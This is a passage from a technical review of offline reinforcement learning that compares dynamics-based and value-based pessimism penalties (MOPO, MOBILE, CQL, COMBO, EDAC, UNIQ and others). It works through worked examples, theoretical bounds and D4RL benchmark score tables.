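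MOPP did better than MOPO on narrow data and worse on varied data. It scored 80.7 to MOPO's 17.8 on walker2d's medium data and 95.4 to 23.7 on hopper's medium-expert data, but 32.3 to 67.5 on hopper's medium-replay data. Zhan and colleagues can also give the planner a new reward or a speed limit without retraining a policy, by changing how it scores or discards trajectories. However, the planner has to run a new search before every action.

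The number of trajectories that pass the threshold could serve as an alarm. If only 3 of 100 pass, the models disagree about nearly everything the robot might do next, and an engineer could program the robot to slow down or hand control to a person. MOPP computes this number at every step but uses it only to decide how many discarded trajectories to put back.

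## Pessimism about dynamics compared with pessimism about values

MOReL and MOPO make a policy cautious where the learner cannot predict the next state well, whereas value pessimism makes it cautious where the data do not support the estimate of long-run return. Both kinds of uncertainty tend to grow with distance from the data, so the two approaches often discourage the same actions, but one can also discourage an action that the other does not discourage at all.

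### One subtraction, different triggers

It is tempting to say that one approach lowers rewards and the other lowers values. But a reward penalty spreads through the value function. If each simulated reward is r − λu, then for a fixed policy the Bellman updates converge to

Q(s, a) − λ E[u(s₀, a₀) + γu(s₁, a₁) + γ²u(s₂, a₂) + …]

where Q is the value without the penalty. Conversely, subtracting an amount Γ from the Bellman target is the same as subtracting it from the reward, because r + γQ − Γ = (r − Γ) + γQ. The real difference is in what makes the penalty large.

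Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, worked out how large it should be. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), starts at the last step of an episode and works backwards. At each step it estimates the backed-up value of every action, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and subtracts Γ(s, a). With high probability, Γ must satisfy

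|estimated backed-up value − true backed-up value| ≤ Γ(s, a)

for every state and action. The "true" backed-up value uses the real dynamics but the learner's own estimate of the next state's value. In MOPO's theory, the matching error involves the policy's real value function, which the learner does not know. In PEVI, only the reward and the dynamics are unknown.

If the condition holds, PEVI's policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of Γ along the best policy's path, so errors elsewhere do not affect the bound. Suppose a good action earns 1 on average and the data contain 100 tries of it, while 50 bad actions earn 0 on average and have one try each. Single rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The bad action with the highest observed reward will appear to be worth about 2.2, so a learner that picks the highest average will almost always choose a bad action. With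 a penalty of 3/√n for n tries, the good action scores about 0.7, and the chance that any bad action scores higher is less than 1%.

Different penalties can play the part of Γ. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat MOPO and MOBILE as two versions of PEVI. MOPO's penalty comes from the uncertainty of the next state. MOBILE samples several next states s′ᵢ from the dynamics models, computes a Bellman target for each, and penalises their spread:

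Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′) − spread of [r + γQ(s′ᵢ, a′ᵢ)]

Akgül and colleagues write the spread as a variance. A standard deviation is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the value.

### A harmless difference and a cliff edge

Suppose two dynamics models predict the result of an action with no immediate reward. In the first case, they differ by 1.0 on a coordinate that affects neither rewards nor later movement, such as the distance a robot has run along an endless track. Both predicted states have a value of 100. In the second case, the models differ by only 0.05, but the robot is at the edge of a cliff. One model predicts that the robot stays on the ledge, where the value is 100, and the other predicts that it falls, where the value is 0.

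| | Harmless coordinate | Cliff edge |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between predicted states | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Backed-up values (γ = 0.99) | 99 and 99 | 99 and 0 |
| Average backed-up value | 99 | 49.5 |
| Average minus 20 × state difference | 79 | 48.5 |
| Average minus standard deviation of backed-up values | 99 | 0 |

Suppose the policy also has a familiar alternative, worth 85 in the first case and 40 in the second. With the dynamics penalty, it takes the alternative in the first case, giving up 14 unnecessarily, and walks to the edge in the second. No other penalty weight gets both cases right, because the first needs a weight below 14 and the second a weight above 190. A halting threshold has the same problem, since any threshold low enough to halt the policy at the cliff also halts it over the harmless difference. An engineer who knew which coordinate was harmless could leave it out of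 the signal, but that would not help at the cliff.

Penalising the spread of backed-up values gives the right answer in both cases, but only because the value estimates are accurate. If the value network smoothed over the cliff and valued the two states at 80 and 75, the penalty would be about 2.5. If both models wrongly predicted that the robot would stay on the ledge, neither penalty would rise.

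### Lowering values without measuring model error

Other methods never compare the predictions of dynamics models. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, train N value networks on the recorded transitions, with no dynamics model at all. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the update is

Qᵢ(s, a) ← r + γ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′)

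They call this method SAC-N. If the networks' estimates are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is about m − cσ. They approximate c as 0.6 for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. Going from ten networks to 500 therefore only about doubles the penalty cσ, yet SAC-N sometimes needed 500 to learn stably.

An and colleagues traced the problem to networks whose value estimates rise and fall together as the action changes. Suppose two networks both value a recorded action at 100, and their estimates rise by 20 and 22 per unit of extra torque. With half a unit more torque, they give 110 and 111. The minimum is 110, so the policy moves towards an action that the data do not support. If the slopes were +20 and −20, the minimum would fall to 90, which would discourage the move. EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds a training term that pushes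 the slopes apart. On the hopper datasets, it needed fewer than 50 networks, while SAC-N needed 200 to 500.

A value ensemble might not help at the cliff. If every value network correctly values the ledge at 100 and the fall at 0, the minimum of their estimates does not reflect the dynamics models' disagreement about which state comes next.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does not estimate uncertainty at all. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to training that lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded actions. When a table holds a separate value for every state and action, the update becomes

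Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′) − α [π(a | s)/π_β(a | s) − 1]

where π is the learned policy, π_β the behaviour policy and α a weight. Suppose the behaviour policy leaps 10% of the time and walks otherwise, and the new policy leaps 90% of the time. CQL lowers the value of leaping by 8α and raises the value of walking by about 0.9α. The average reduction under the new policy is 7.1α, and this average is never negative. With a large enough α, CQL therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's value in each recorded state, though it may overrate individual actions.

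The penalty on leaping would still be 8α if the data contained 100,000 leaps and the learner could predict exactly where they led. Better data can reduce the penalty only through α, which must be large enough to outweigh the sampling error and can shrink as the dataset grows. In practice, CQL lowers the value estimates of whichever actions currently have the highest ones, since the policy is about to choose those actions.

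COMBO applies the same idea to simulated data. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, kept most of MOPO's implementation but replaced its reward penalty. In the table version, the update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′) − β [ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)]/d_f(s, a)

Here ρ is how often a state-action pair appears in the policy's rollouts, d is how often it appears in the data, d_f is how often it appears in the mixture used for training, and β is a weight. If the mixture is half recorded steps and half rollout steps, COMBO lowers the value of a pair found only in rollouts by 2β and raises the value of a pair found only in the data by the same amount. The formula contains no estimate of the model's error, so the penalty is the same whether the model extrapolates correctly or not.

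| Method | Dynamics model? | What makes the penalty large |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Yes | A model predicts a wide spread of next states |
| MOBILE | Yes | The sampled next states lead to different values |
| COMBO | Yes | A pair is more common in rollouts than in the data |
| CQL | No | The policy takes an action more often than the behaviour policy did |
| EDAC | No | The value networks disagree |

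### What the theory says about the choice

PEVI's guarantee needs a valid Γ for every state and action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) lists this pointwise uncertainty estimate as a requirement of the method. Jin and colleagues can compute one when the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features φ(s, a):

Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

The matrix Λ is the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded transitions. If each state-action pair has its own feature, Γ is β/√(n + 1) for a pair with n recorded visits. PEVI defines its condition in terms of values, but the penalty proven to meet it here depends only on how well the data cover an action, so it would not distinguish the harmless coordinate from the cliff edge. The formula also relies on a linear structure that neural networks lack.

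Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, avoid pointwise estimates by comparing whole models. They keep every candidate model P that is close on the recorded data to the best-fitting one, and choose the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π: min over plausible P of J_P(π)

J_P(π) is the policy's return in model P. This is pessimism about dynamics, but return decides which model counts as the worst. A difference on a harmless coordinate has no effect, while at the cliff the worst model is the one in which the robot falls. If the real dynamics are among the |M| candidates, then with probability 1 − δ the shortfall against any rival policy is at most a constant times

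1/(1 − γ)² · √(C ln(|M|/δ)/n)

where n is the number of recorded transitions. C is the largest ratio, over the candidate models, of the average squared error on the rival's state-action pairs to that on the data. C can be small even if the rival visits unrecorded states. For example, if the candidates differ only in one friction coefficient that is the same everywhere, slow movements can reveal it and the model can then predict fast ones. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) later proved a tighter bound for a version of the same algorithm.

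Theoretical results for methods without a dynamics model often also assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the chosen value class gives another function in that class. Enlarging the class can break this property. Uehara and Sun assume only that the model class contains the true dynamics, although they note that this is usually a stronger assumption than having the true values in a value class. Their worst-case search is also hard to implement with neural networks. PhyB's weighting of low-value models is a similar but more practical approach, applied one step at a time.

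Uncertainty Bellman equations show how disagreement at single steps adds up to uncertainty about the whole return. For a given policy, let w(s) be the variance, across plausible models, of the expected value of the next state. The recursion

W(s) = γ² w(s) + γ² E[W(s′)]

gives an upper bound on the variance of the policy's value. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, replaced w with a smaller term that accounts for randomness in the environment and the policy, which makes the result exact. In their small example, the variance at the starting state is 15.7, while the older recursion gives 21.3. The two agree when both the dynamics and the policy are deterministic.

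In that deterministic case, if w = 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, then W is 0.98/0.02, or about 49, so the standard deviation of the return is about 7. Penalties equal to each step's standard deviation would add up to 99, about 14 times as much. This suggests that step-by-step penalties can be far too cautious. But the recursion assumes that the models' errors in different states are independent, and a neural network that is wrong in one state is often wrong in similar ones. If all the errors moved together, 99 would be the right figure. Luis and colleagues used the equation to encourage exploration in online learning, so their experiments do not show how well it would work as an offline penalty.

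### Freedom to leave the data

MOPO's results on two tasks that require new behaviour are the main argument for pessimism about dynamics. In *COMBO*, Yu and colleagues compared four methods on those tasks and added a third task, in which a robot arm trained on data from opening a door must close one.

| Task | Best recorded episode | CQL | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah-jump (return) | 1,809 | 741 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 5,309 |
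| Ant-angle (return) | 2,312 | 2,473 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,777 |
| Door closing (success rate) | 100% | 37% | 66% | 43% | 98% |

On halfcheetah-jump, MOPO, which is pessimistic about dynamics, had a return more than five times CQL's. COMBO, which is pessimistic about values, did better still with a penalty adapted from CQL. Unlike these two methods, CQL had no model to predict the results of its own actions. Training on simulated steps seems to be what lets a policy go beyond the data, and it can be combined with either kind of pessimism.

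RAVL and EDAC allow a similar comparison, because both take the minimum over value networks but only RAVL uses a dynamics model. Sims and colleagues explain that EDAC penalises next actions that differ from the behaviour policy's, while RAVL mainly penalises edge-of-reach states. RAVL scored 78.7 to EDAC's 65.9 on halfcheetah's medium data and 74.9 to 61.3 on medium-replay. EDAC scored higher on hopper's medium data, 101.6 to 90.6, so RAVL's greater freedom to depart from the behaviour policy does not always help.

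Model-free methods also differ in how closely they follow the data. On the medium datasets, An and colleagues found that EDAC and SAC-N chose a wider range of actions than CQL. This is as expected, since CQL penalises any unusual action, while EDAC penalises only those whose values are uncertain. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random and expert data for walker2d and halfcheetah, and CQL's performance fell as the random share grew. One likely reason is that expert actions became rarer, so CQL penalised them more.

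Yu and colleagues attribute COMBO's advantage over MOPO to MOPO's inaccurate uncertainty signal. When they fitted a straight line from the largest learned variance to the true model error on halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, the signal predicted the error poorly. The same signal had ranked errors reasonably well in Lu and colleagues' tests, but their robots did not have to learn a new task. However, a more accurate signal would not necessarily have made MOPO match COMBO, since MOPO did no better on halfcheetah-jump with the true prediction error as its penalty.

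### When the dynamics model improves

When MOPO and MOBILE use the true dynamics of the D4RL robots, their penalties vanish, and training on short rollouts often collapses. CQL and EDAC cannot fail this way because they use no simulated states. Kumar and colleagues point out that the updates in such methods evaluate unrecorded actions, but only in recorded states.

Sims and colleagues group COMBO with the methods that fail as models improve, but their argument from vanishing penalties does not apply to it. COMBO's penalty depends on how often a state-action pair appears in the rollouts and the data, and a perfect model does not reduce the penalty to zero. The penalty discourages transitions into unfamiliar states, including those that lead to edge-of-reach states. However, it is at most β/(1 − f), where f is the share of recorded data in the training mixture. An uncorrected value estimate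 can grow past any fixed limit, so whether COMBO would still work with the true dynamics probably depends on β. The drawback of a penalty that never vanishes is that COMBO remains conservative about simulated steps even when they are exactly right.

### Scores with learned models

Sims and colleagues collected D4RL scores for several methods in 2024.

| Data | CQL | EDAC | MOPO | COMBO | MOBILE |
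|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, random | 31.3 | 28.4 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 46.9 | 65.9 | 73.0 | 54.2 | 74.6 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | 45.3 | 61.3 | 72.1 | 55.1 | 71.7 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 95.0 | 106.3 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, random | 5.3 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 17.9 | 31.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 61.9 | 101.6 | 62.8 | 97.2 | 106.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 86.3 | 101.0 | 103.5 | 89.5 | 103.9 |
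| Hopper, medium-expert | 96.9 | 110.7 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 112.6 |
| Walker2d, random | 5.4 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 17.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.5 | 92.5 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 87.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 76.8 | 87.1 | 85.6 | 56.0 | 89.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 109.1 | 114.7 | 112.9 | 103.3 | 115.2 |
| Average | 61.6 | 76.0 | 70.3 | 66.8 | 80.0 |

MOBILE has the highest average, which fits the argument that disagreement matters most where it changes the value. EDAC, which uses no dynamics model, comes second. The order of the other methods is less informative, because the scores come from different sets of experiments. COMBO's scores are the same as in its 2021 paper. MOPO's average is almost twice the 36.7 in its original paper, and its score on hopper's medium data rose from 28.0 to 62.8. The algorithm is the same, so the gain must come from different settings, code or versions of the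 data.

COMBO scores far higher than MOPO did originally, but Lu and colleagues brought MOPO-style methods to 65.2, close to COMBO's average, through tuning alone. On these robots, tuning seems to matter about as much as the choice between the two penalties. COMBO still has an advantage, because its researchers chose its settings without running policies in the real environment.

Scores for model-free methods are no more stable. On hopper's medium data, CQL's original paper reported 86.6, while An and colleagues got 61.9 for the same method. On medium-replay, An and colleagues got the higher score, 86.3 compared with 48.6 in the original paper.

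Newer comparisons give broadly similar results. In the 2026 NEUBAY experiments, the best average for a rival model-based method was 83.6 over the same twelve tasks. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists published results for the nine datasets other than the random ones, with averages of 92.9 for EDAC, 83.5 for SAC-N and 78.3 for CQL. MOBILE's scores in the table average 96.7 on the same nine.

### Where value ensembles fail

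SAC-N scores 40.8 on hopper's medium dataset in Upadhyay's table, against 100.3 in An and colleagues' own experiments. An and colleagues needed 500 networks for this dataset. A user who trains too few networks may get a poor policy and have no way to notice it offline.

Small datasets also cause problems. In one Adroit task, a robotic hand must turn a pen to a target position, and the dataset contains 5,000 steps of human demonstrations. SAC-N scored 9.5 on this task, while behaviour cloning scored 25.8. EDAC's diversity term raised the score to 52.1, but on the hammering and ball-moving tasks EDAC scored below 1, as did SAC-N and An and colleagues' own runs of CQL on most of those datasets. No method in their comparison did well on those two tasks, so the low scores are weak evidence about the choice of pessimism.

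### Cost and tuning

A value ensemble is cheaper than its size suggests, because a graphics processor can run the networks in parallel. An and colleagues measured the following on hopper's medium data:

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 updates | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| EDAC | 30.8 | 1.8 |
| CQL | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N with 500 networks | 44.1 | 5.1 |

Model-based methods must also train the dynamics models and generate rollouts. MOBILE then needs value estimates for ten sampled next states to compute each penalty. Sims and colleagues found that RAVL took about 13% less time per round of training and about 70% less in total, mostly because it needed fewer rounds on most datasets.

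Sampling also adds noise. With ten samples from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. Akgül and colleagues avoid this noise with MOMBO, which passes the mean and variance of the predicted next state through the value network one layer at a time. This takes the equivalent of two evaluations instead of ten. MOMBO learned faster than the sampling methods and reached similar final scores, but it still relies on the dynamics model's estimate of its uncertainty.

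Each of these methods has a setting that controls how pessimistic it is. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which concerns sequences of medical treatments, found PEVI highly sensitive to the scale of its penalty even in a toy example. Implementation details also affect performance. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), CQL's performance dropped by 17% without a particular way of keeping actions within their limits, and improved significantly with more sampled actions, a lower policy learning rate and a different activation function.

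COMBO's offline tuning rule is to try a few settings and keep the one that gives simulated actions the lowest values relative to recorded ones. This guards against overestimation but favours the most cautious setting tried, so the result depends on which settings the user includes.

UNIQ tries to set the scale of a value ensemble's disagreement automatically. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates an unrecorded action. IQL places a state's value somewhere between the average and the best of the actions recorded there, and UNIQ moves it towards the average where its value networks disagree. To decide how much disagreement is a lot, it borrows from conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set thresholds. For each held-out transition it computes

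|r + γV(s′) − V(s)|

and takes a high quantile of these numbers, q̂. Its measure of uncertainty is the networks' standard deviation divided by q̂. A standard deviation of 2 counts as low if q̂ is 4 and as high if q̂ is 0.5.

This corrects the units, but q̂ is a single number for the whole dataset. Upadhyay describes it as a scale factor rather than a guarantee for each state. It also measures only how consistent the value estimates are with each other. If V were 50 too high in every state, the held-out errors would change by only 0.5 with γ = 0.99.

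UNIQ averaged 85.2 on the nine datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL. It used 250 MB of memory, compared with an estimated 2,500 MB for EDAC. In tests with one random seed, removing the conformal scaling cut the score on hopper's medium-replay data from 59.3 to 16.1. In the main results, the score on the same dataset is 101.6, averaged over three seeds that include this one. If the 59.3 were part of that average, the other two seeds would have to average about 123, so the 59.3 and the 101.6 probably come from different runs.

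The calibration did not remove the need for tuning. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the networks' disagreement from its value targets. With κ = 1, it scored 77.4 on walker2d's medium data but 13.7 on hopper's medium-replay data. Lowering κ to 0 raised these scores to 82.5 and 58.1. Upadhyay therefore sets κ separately for each task, using held-out data.

A method may also combine the two kinds of pessimism. *VIPO*, a model-based method motivated by the concern that heuristic uncertainty estimates can be unreliable, uses feedback from value estimation to train the dynamics model itself. The value function then helps determine which prediction errors the model corrects, as well as how much to penalise them afterwards.
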